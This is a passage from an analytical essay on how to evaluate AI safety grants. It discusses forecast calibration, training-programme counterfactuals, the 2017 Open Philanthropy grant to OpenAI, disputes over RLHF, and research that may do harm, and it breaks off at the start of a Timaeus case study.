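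Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, then found that some of these grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. But leaving out the unknown grants probably makes the fund's results look better than they were, because people publicise their successes more than their failures. The unknown grants were also larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere deliberately kept the exercise low-effort, but writing to six more people would have narrowed the range considerably.

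Sempere's grades also depend on whose expectations he compared the results with. The fund had published its reasons for each grant, but he sometimes found them opaque, so he had to supply part of the benchmark himself, two years later and knowing the outcomes.

Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere graded the grant "more successful than expected", although he thought its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he couldn't measure. Oxford's case study had the same problem with the view count for Bostrom's talk.

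The other covers a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which the centre covered its own costs. The organiser had an interest in saying so, but unlike the number of views, this is at least evidence about what would have happened without the grant.

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to get much better results. A fund that favored such applicants would have fewer failures, but it might also make less difference, because someone who has been making videos unpaid, for example, may well carry on without a grant.

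### Why the individual grades stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant he graded and showed the assessments to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He otherwise kept them private because grantees might find public grades unfair or stressful, and a bad review could lead others to treat a researcher poorly. He thought most of the grantees who failed had taken reasonable risks, and that some of his own judgements might be wrong.

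These are good reasons not to publish a grade for one person's $30,000 grant, but they are much weaker for an organisation with a staff and a budget of millions. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the fund from checking the grades or learning which kinds of grant keep failing. Publishing averages by type of grant would help, but readers could easily guess who had failed. One of the fund's managers has listed seven types worth evaluating, and 23 grants divided among them would leave about three in each.

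The fund later commissioned some retrospective evaluation, but its managers were unhappy with the results and began looking for a better approach. Partly to reduce bias, they also planned to have outside groups examine grants that pay people to learn new skills. They expected to publish the findings eventually.

The managers receive progress reports that outsiders can't see. After a critic complained publicly about grants that seemed to have produced little, a manager offered to compare the critic's list with those reports. Making the same comparison for a random sample of grants would show how often projects that look like failures from outside have produced something. Readers need to know that rate to interpret Sempere's six unknowns.

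### Why hits-based funders grade portfolios

Sempere found the success rate disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, in which a few large successes make up for many failures.

For a hits-based funder, "as successful as expected" can refer to the average result or the most likely one. If each grant has a one-in-ten chance of a large effect and otherwise achieves nothing, about nine in ten will fall short of the average, but all will at least match the most likely result, which is no effect. An assessor therefore can't tell from a success rate of 48 or 65 per cent whether a fund takes the right amount of risk. That requires knowing how large the successes were, but Sempere's top grade covers everything from a slightly better paper than expected to the founding of an important organisation.

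Grading a portfolio means adding up the value of all the grants, including the failures, and comparing it with what they cost. Good and bad luck then partly cancel out, but only over many grants. Suppose each of one funder's grants has a 10 per cent chance of being a big success, and each of another's has a 5 per cent chance. An assessor would need about 430 grants from each funder to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Coefficient Giving would take nearly two years to make that many grants at its 2025 pace. With 23 grants each, the better funder could expect 2.3 big successes and the other 1.2.

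Grading a whole portfolio still requires deciding how much credit the funder deserves for the results. If one success provides half the value of a portfolio and the funder deserves only half the credit for it, the portfolio is worth a quarter less. Most of an evaluation budget should therefore go to the few grants that seem to have had very large effects, good or bad.

Some funders apply the same idea to people. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a system in which individual grantmakers receive their own budgets, which grow if they make good grants. Luck is an even bigger problem here. If 20 equally skilled people each make ten grants with a 5 per cent chance of a big success, about eight of them will have at least one. Raising the budgets of those eight would reward luck alone. Forecasts can provide more evidence from each grant, because a grantmaker can predict several things about it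 and find out within a year or two which of them happened.

### Open Philanthropy's predictions

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has graded its own grants on a large scale. When its staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the internal write-up, each with a probability and a date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives examples such as a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by 2018, and a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. The published scores combine all the funder's causes, including vaccines and farm animal welfare, so they don't show how well its AI staff predicted.

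By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. Prieto measured their accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The staff averaged 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent.

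Prieto divides the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- *Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often such events happened. It is zero if 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance came true, and so on for every other probability.
- *Resolution* measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Someone who gives every event the same probability has a resolution of zero.
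- *Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. If a share b of all the events came true, it is b × (1 − b), which is highest when b is one half.

About 51 per cent of the events happened, so the uncertainty term was 0.250. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, so miscalibration contributed 0.004 to the Brier score (0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217).

The staff were therefore well calibrated but not very good at telling which events would happen. They could have achieved the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, with 69 per cent of one group and 31 per cent of the other coming true. Prieto reports that most forecasts took seconds or minutes, and doubts that spending much more time on them would be worthwhile.

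A footnote on the Open Philanthropy page gives the results at each level of confidence:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain. Only five of the eight events they rated above 90 per cent happened. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had a 90 per cent chance of happening, three or more would fail to happen only about 4 per cent of the time. Forecasts of 10–20 per cent and 70–80 per cent showed milder signs of overconfidence.

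The person who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, because that person was in touch with the grantee. Prieto acknowledges that staff might choose easy questions or settle unclear cases in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 45 per cent had not been scored, often because the grant was still active and staff waited until they considered a renewal. A funder could test for both problems with little effort by having a colleague score a random tenth of the predictions, including overdue ones.

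Good prediction scores would still not show that the grants were good. A grantmaker who gives a project a 10 per cent chance of success scores well if it fails. Someone could also predict perfectly which papers a team would publish without knowing whether anyone needed them. Only about 2 per cent of the predictions were about something going wrong, so they also show little about how well staff anticipate harm.

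The 2022 figures appear to be the latest that are public. Coefficient Giving closed its separate fund for forecasting projects on 30 March 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their own grants. GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, is more open and publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, where outsiders can compare them with events. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on the 198 forecasts, out of 660, that had come due. GiveWell's staff had been slightly overconfident too, and they and their grantees were often too optimistic about how quickly work would get done. That bias would be especially harmful in AI safety, where a benefit may be worth little if it arrives late.

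### AI Safety Camp's cost per researcher

AI Safety Camp puts people who are new to the field into small teams, each with a research mentor, for a project lasting a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. In *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin judged that the camp's largest contribution was producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and tried to estimate the cost of each one.

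Holton and Yagudin tracked 101 participants in three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something other than their camp project afterwards. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. The two also surveyed alumni, and 24 of the 249 replied. Four of those called the camp pivotal.

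From this the assessors estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become researchers because of the camp. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so the cost per new researcher comes to between $6,000 and $60,000. Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 uses the two middle estimates. Applying all four of their conversion rates gives a much wider range:

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost each, $60,000 camp | Cost each, $300,000 camp |
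|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who began publishing after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Those who began publishing and had no earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| As for survey respondents, assuming that the camp converted nobody who didn't reply | 1.6% | $37,400 | $186,800 |

The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest. The assessors reasonably preferred the 7.9 per cent, but it is still a judgement, rather than a measurement, of what would have happened otherwise. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in the subject, and some of the eight would probably have entered the field another way.

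Even a correct cost per researcher would leave out what other funders spent. One reader of the assessment described starting in alignment at the camp while taking a course, then attending two rounds of the MATS programme and doing independent research on a grant. Each programme could count this researcher among its results, though none paid the full cost.

The assessors disclose that Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp, and they present one of them, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers it produced. They also published their least favourable estimates. The camp's organisers then quoted the headline range in their fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

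Holton and Yagudin could not measure how good the new researchers were. In the discussion below their assessment, one of them converted the result into quality-adjusted research years, the unit the Center for AI Safety had used, and first got 333 per $1 million. Applying a 20 per cent yearly discount and assuming that only half the recruits would become scientists lowered the estimate to about 75. A three-year delay before they started work would halve it again.

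### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

The camp's assessment is still one of the best available. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

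Thomas-Walters found MATS among the most open. In one of its surveys, 78 per cent of alumni said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10 per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. A newer survey, from 2025, received 123 replies, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes them as coming mostly from engaged and successful alumni.

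Thomas-Walters was most struck by the 30 per cent of MATS alumni who would have taken part without a stipend. Such motivated people were likely to enter the field anyway, so the programme may be taking credit for choosing participants well. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster. If so, the counterfactual is that they enter later, and a programme that brings someone in a year early should get credit for one year's work rather than a whole career.

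Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without publishing them. These may well be better than anything an outsider could do, because judging AI safety work takes specialist knowledge. But other donors and programmes can't learn from them.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference in how many work in AI safety would probably be due to the programme. Programmes already have the application scores, and people's jobs are often public. The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. If 60 per cent of those narrowly accepted and 45 per cent of those narrowly rejected ended up in the field, a study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. MATS takes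 around 120 fellows at a time, and most of them are not close to the cutoff, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

A member of ML4Good, another programme, objected that ML4Good's top three participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that this method would never compare those three with anyone. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible. The comparison would be more useful for deciding whether to fund a larger cohort than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

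It also wouldn't show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If they would have, the programme changed who got the job without adding a researcher to the field. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final list, which is easy to do and provides information that can't be obtained by surveying grantees.

### Forecasting what a donation will change

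Counterfactuals are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so a funder could estimate them before making the grant. In the summer of 2026, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool tried this on 18 open AI safety proposals. For each one, the tool estimated the chance that outsiders would act on the project's new work by the end of 2028, in a way that cost them something and left a public record. It made three estimates, for a donor who gave nothing, part of the request, or all of it. Four of the proposals show how much the results varied:

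| Proposal | Outcome | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1M | 39% | 70% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes report using its tools in official tests | $1.96M | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
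| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety organisations use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

Across all 18, full funding raised the average chance from 33 to 47 per cent. The estimate for no donation allows for other donors stepping in, which may be why Timaeus, a research organisation, has a fairly good chance of success but gains little from one donor's money. Open Philanthropy's predictions would record only the 49 per cent, which could make the donation look much more important than it was.

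Nobody can check the difference for a single grant, because the donor either gives or doesn't. A funder could check it roughly across hundreds of proposals, by seeing whether funded and unfunded ones each succeeded as often as the tool predicted. The outcomes are also not comparable. The camp and Transluce each gain ten percentage points, and the camp costs far less, but an AI company's official use of a tool may matter much more than a safety group's use of a camp project. None of the outcomes would show that the work was correct, or that acting on it did more good than harm.

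### How far experts agree about safety proposals

Someone still has to decide which projects are promising and which outcomes are worth predicting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much AI safety researchers agree on these judgments and whether AI models can predict their preferences. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. A language model had written the proposals from questions based on real ones. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

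Baig and colleagues found that a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others in the group 53 per cent of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance, and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons. The final test used only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, and the estimated agreement on those 92 pairs was 77 per cent.

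The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 60 per cent of the pairs, and almost all the others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the disagreement between the researchers was avoidable. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would not settle the 23 per cent of cases in which they held different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21 per cent in which they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

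A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A grantmaker usually has more time and can question the applicant. So the test probably understates how much experts would agree after a proper investigation, though it may be a fair guide to how much reviewers agree when they have many applications to get through.

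The researchers could also have agreed and been wrong, since nobody carried out the projects to check. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement against results, though only for AI agents. The agents read a new paper, proposed five small experiments and predicted their results. The predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment the agents ranked first was better than the one they proposed first.

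A funder that uses a panel could ask each reviewer for a confidence rating as well as a score, and treat a one-point difference between two proposals as noise. Funders should be similarly cautious about a review by one person. A second grader working from the same information might well have given different grades to several of the 23 grants Sempere reviewed.

### What an impact framework would have recorded

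Payback and the REF assess effects outside academia, while AI safety funders have mostly based their grades on what someone expected or on what is easy to count.

| Exercise | What it recorded | What Payback or the REF would have added | What they would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's review | Results compared with expectations | Who used the work, and what changed | Whether the result was a surprise |
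| Open Philanthropy's predictions | Whether staff foresaw particular events | Effects that nobody had thought to predict | The quality of the grantmaker's judgement |
| AI Safety Camp assessment | New researchers and the cost of each | What those researchers' work later changed | An estimate of who would have joined anyway |
| Forecasts for 18 proposals | How much a donation might raise the chance of use | Evidence that the use happened, and what followed | What would happen without the money |
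| TASTE | Researchers' preferences between proposals | Everything that happens after the proposal | How far judges agree before they confer |

Some of these grants would not fit the frameworks. The REF would reject Miles's videos and the Moscow centre because neither is based on a university's research. Payback assessors could put the camp under research capacity, but they would describe the careers that followed rather than estimate how many of them the camp had caused.

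The frameworks are much better than forecast scoring at finding unexpected effects. The Australian grant for work on heart muscle disease helped lead to a business that exports most of its services, which no grantmaker would have listed as a prediction. An interviewer who asks open questions about what happened after a grant may find such effects, but someone scoring old forecasts will only look for the events that were predicted.

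The two approaches need different records, and a funder can collect both. When it makes a grant, it could write down a few dated predictions, including at least one about use by outsiders and one about possible harm, and estimate the chance of each with and without its money. Two or three years later, someone other than the grantmaker could score the predictions, then interview the grantee and some likely users about anything the predictions missed. This would be too much work for every $3,000 grant, but a funder could do it for all large grants and a random sample of small ones.

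## A grant that may have done harm: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. People who know the grant well still disagree about whether it made AI safer, made it more dangerous or hardly mattered. Better records could settle only part of that argument, because these people also disagree about whether OpenAI's success has been good for the world.

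Oxford's case study on the Future of Humanity Institute counted Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk as an unqualified success. The $114.8 million it claimed probably includes the OpenAI grant, which would be about a quarter of the total.

### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money itself. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the funder, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment and on future policy problems.

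Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two laboratories most likely to matter if AI transformed the world within 20 years. It thought that in that case OpenAI would have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It found planning ten years ahead very hard, and a close relationship with a leading laboratory looked useful in many futures. It also hoped the partnership would make safety research a more respectable career.

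At the time, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). The funder also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

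Open Philanthropy wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. It did not discuss the possibility that the money would bring dangerous AI sooner. The published page is only a summary, so staff may have considered this elsewhere.

### What followed

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and other technology companies rushed to match it. A year later Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat.

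The original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reports that the foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the technology's risks. In 2026 the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The safety of AI models is one of four areas these grants cover, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

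The foundation can promise $25 billion only because OpenAI became enormously valuable, and the grant's critics object to that growth. An assessor who counted the promise as follow-on funding, as the evaluators of the American pilot grants counted later funding, would credit Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant with attracting more than 800 times its value.

OpenAI's current safety practice also doesn't settle whether the grant did harm. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

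Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI had become a positive force for reducing risk. OpenAI is plainly still a leading laboratory. Open Philanthropy also planned an in-depth review after three years but doesn't appear to have published one.

### Did it help, harm or make little difference?

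Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Holden Karnofsky*, 2023). Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal. But OpenAI had also set some important precedents, and he thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's general record, because much of the grant's purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

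There is little public evidence about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, writes that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz adds that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and that he was unsure how much could legally be made public. The failed attempt to remove Altman weakens the case for the grant, because the directors turned out to have less power than their formal position suggested, but it doesn't show that buying a seat was a bad bet in 2017.

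In an early criticism of the grant, Hoffman argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have been getting something else, the funder's endorsement as an AI safety project. That endorsement may have drawn safety-minded people into a laboratory that mostly worked on making AI more capable. In a later online debate, one defender of the grant guessed that such people had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The defender didn't think most of them were there because of the grant, and still thought the grant had probably done good.

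Other critics worry about the money. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million would have covered nearly a third of its expenses that year.

Moskovitz replies that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, most likely by raising its next round of funding sooner, though its first backers might have given more instead. He considers it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and hopes that the funder's involvement slowed the development of AI slightly. He is defending his own donation, but he also saw how another AI laboratory, Vicarious, raised money while he was on its board.

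One person who disagreed compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one breakthrough from 63 to 73 per cent. Moskovitz called this a bad analogy because an exciting story and smaller milestones had been enough to attract investors at Vicarious. If so, a laboratory short of money can raise more before it has a breakthrough.

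If Moskovitz is right, the money made little difference, but no other donor would have put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board or given OpenAI the approval of the largest funder in AI safety. An assessor who accepts his argument should therefore spend most of their time asking former directors and employees about the board seat and the endorsement, and little on OpenAI's accounts.

### The same dispute over a research method

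People also disagree about some of the safety research done at OpenAI, including work on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano, who co-invented the method, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

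In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that researchers needed to build reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a simple method, before they could progress on harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people cannot easily judge. He also argues that companies would have developed something similar once it became profitable, so the work mostly made the method available earlier. In a footnote added long after publication, he guesses that all of this work, including some on early language models, brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

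Critics say that the method made AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which sped up development. They also worry that it hides problems by training models to look well behaved whether or not they are. Christiano answers that the method was not yet very important to companies' profits. He also argues that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes.

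In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who now runs the grantmaking project Lightcone Commons, disputed the claim about profits, pointing to ChatGPT's success. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought it forward by one to four weeks, and thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

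Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided a rough test. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its bad behaviour as a sign that other methods could not produce a saleable product. Another commenter thought that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Both explanations fit the chatbot's behaviour, so the episode gave little reason to prefer one over the other.

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of two to 16. More evidence could narrow that gap, but they might still disagree about whether the effect was good. Christiano thinks it may have been better for the public to notice AI earlier, because people would otherwise have underestimated it for longer and then faced more abrupt change. Habryka fears that it brought in more competitors and made regulation harder.

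### What Payback and the REF would record

A Payback assessor of the OpenAI grant would count the laboratory's papers as knowledge, its trained researchers as capacity, and ChatGPT under both products and economic benefits. A panel could easily give the grant high marks in most categories. The assessor could mention a race between companies in the text, but this would not lower any score. The Future of Work evaluators' categories are more neutral, but they don't include a negative score either.

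Under the REF's rules, the grade would depend on whether the work made a distinct and material contribution. Someone who thinks the grant shaped OpenAI could argue for four stars, while someone who agrees with Moskovitz about the money and thinks the board seat achieved nothing would leave it unclassified. The scale has no grade below unclassified for a panel member who thinks the grant did enormous damage. RLHF would do better than the grant, because a published method used in a hugely popular product makes an ideal case study.

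Izzi and Murray (2019) point out that impact case studies typically assume that uptake leads to good results, so that the worst possible outcome is no impact. The person writing a case study rarely looks for harm, and a university has no reason to submit one that describes any.

### Research on "grimpact"

Derrick, Faria and colleagues (2018), in *Towards characterising negative impact*, introduced the word "grimpact" for research that harms society. They examined three cases:

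- A 1998 paper in *The Lancet* implied a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination in the UK fell to 80 per cent, well below the 95 per cent needed to protect the whole population.
- A Cambridge researcher's app collected data from an estimated 50 million Facebook profiles, which the company Cambridge Analytica used for political targeting.
- Academic economists lent support to financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis. Of 15 who had ties to private financial firms, 13 did not disclose them in the academic publications that an earlier study had checked.

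Derrick and colleagues found four common features. The normal exchange between researchers and the people affected by their work had broken down, and it was hard to say who was to blame. Researchers had gone beyond acceptable academic conduct. The harm had spread quickly to people who knew little about the original research, and was hard to stop. *The Lancet* retracted the vaccine paper in 2010, but campaigners kept using its claims.

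Some of this fits OpenAI. Once ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product, no funder could have stopped the race, and responsibility for it is spread among researchers, investors and rival companies. But the critics' case does not depend on misconduct, and Open Philanthropy, unlike most of those economists, disclosed its personal ties. A later article, *Grimpact time to acknowledge the dark side of the impact agenda* (Derrick and Benneworth, 2019), drew on four cases and concluded that misconduct alone had not caused the harm.

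The researchers deliberately chose extreme cases, in which few scholars doubt that the effects were bad. Their work can therefore help an assessor notice harm that a success story leaves out. It is less useful when people agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was harmful.

Their proposals are fairly general. Derrick and colleagues argue that systems that reward researchers for good effects should also hold them accountable for bad ones and watch for warning signs such as misconduct or lost control over data. Derrick and Benneworth think the "implicit optimism" of assessment leaves universities unprepared when research does damage, and they call for rules to prevent harm and limit its spread. Reed et al. define impact evaluation as an assessment of both positive and negative effects. *Responsible research impact* calls for ethical guidelines on who might be harmed and who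 should be held accountable for it.

A funder could adopt the wider definition immediately by adding a question about harm to every evaluation. Accountability is harder to introduce, because grantees who expect to be punished for bad effects will be slower to report them. *But, what if the research impacts are not always good news?*, from CREAF, an ecological research centre in Catalonia, suggests that following up how research is being used is a more practical starting point, since unexpected effects are especially hard to predict when nobody does this. Open Philanthropy's planned reviews were a form of follow-up, but a grant's most important effects may come after its last payment. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT more than two years after the grant's three-year term ended.

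### Sign uncertainty

By the end of 2020, the funder had a term for part of this problem. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses "sign uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether achieving a goal would be good or bad for the world, as distinct from doubt about whether anyone can achieve it. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards.

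The funder illustrates the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

The possible harm halves the expected value and doubles the cost per unit, from $25,000 to $50,000. If the harm were 200 units, the second grant would be worth nothing on average, though it would still be twice as likely to help as to hurt.

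The possibility of harm matters a great deal for hits-based giving. If a risky project fails, the funder loses its money and the chance to spend it elsewhere, but a harmful project can do damage worth many times the grant. A single one could cancel out the successes in the rest of the portfolio.

Open Philanthropy gave many goals in AI governance low priority for this reason. It preferred to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, along with training, policy advice and a few aims it had come to see as positive, such as better ways to check that advanced AI systems are safe. It thought sign uncertainty was more common in governance than in technical alignment research.

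The argument over RLHF suggests that grants for technical work are not much less likely to do harm. Training programmes carry the same risk, since some of the people they bring into the field will go on to make AI more capable. If a funder avoids every grant that might do harm, it may give up its influence over the organisations that matter most. The OpenAI grant was an attempt to gain that influence.

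### Grading a grant whose effects people dispute

A funder can ask graders first how much a grant changed, then how likely it is that the change was good. If they agree that a grant had an effect of 100 units, with a 60 per cent chance that it was good and a 40 per cent chance that it was bad, its expected value is 20 units. A grant that certainly did 20 units of good has the same expected value. A single score would not distinguish the two, although the first deserves much more investigation.

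Whether a grant did good or harm overall often depends on the size of its separate effects. In the online debate about this grant, one person thought it would be an excellent trade if it sped up the AI race by 0.001 per cent but made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment. Another thought, without much confidence, that a speed-up of 0.1 per cent would outweigh the same gain. Both could be right, in which case the answer depends on how large the speed-up was. Graders should therefore estimate the effects on speed, safety research, board decisions and careers separately before they judge the total.

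A funder can also publish each grader's score with a sentence of explanation, so that donors can see disagreement that an average would hide. If three graders give a grant +80, 0 and −60, its average is about +7, the same as for a grant that all three score at +7 because they think it did little.

But a dissenting score may reflect the grader's opinion of AI companies in general. Someone who thinks all work on more powerful AI is harmful will give a low score to any grant to an AI company, so their score is weak evidence about this particular decision. The funder could check by asking the same people to score several such grants. If a critic gives them all −60, the disagreement is about strategy, and the funder should debate it once rather than for every grant. The choice of graders also affects the result. In 2017 two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI, so a panel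 drawn from its usual experts might have produced little dissent.

The remaining option is to *grade the decision*, using only what the funder could have known at the time. On the published record, Open Philanthropy deserves credit for explaining how it expected the grant to work, disclosing its conflicts of interest and setting questions whose answers might later reflect badly on it. It deserves a lower mark for not estimating the possible harm. It also described no plan for keeping its influence after three years, although it had said that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. A grader could have made both criticisms in 2017.

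The objection to this method is that it can excuse almost any grant, because the funder writes its own grant file and a persuasive file can support a terrible grant. Graders may also disagree about the decision for the same reasons they disagree about the outcome, since someone who thought in 2017 that OpenAI would start a dangerous race would have rejected the grant. And a funder that never looks at outcomes can't find out that its reasoning keeps leading it to bad grants. Grading decisions is fairer to the grantmaker, but a funder considering a seat on another AI company's board would still need to know what Karnofsky's seat achieved.

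## One AI safety grant scored by several methods

In August 2023, four people gave a total of $143,200 to a handful of researchers who wanted to study how structure forms inside neural networks. The four were *regrantors*, people who award grants at their own discretion from budgets provided by the platform Manifund. The researchers launched an organisation called Timaeus that October. In June 2026 it merged into Resolution, which soon afterwards received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant.

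This AI safety grant is much more typical than the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Manifund publishes proposals and progress reports, so outsiders can compare what the team promised with what it did. The scores, probabilities and estimates of hours below are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

### What the team promised and what it did

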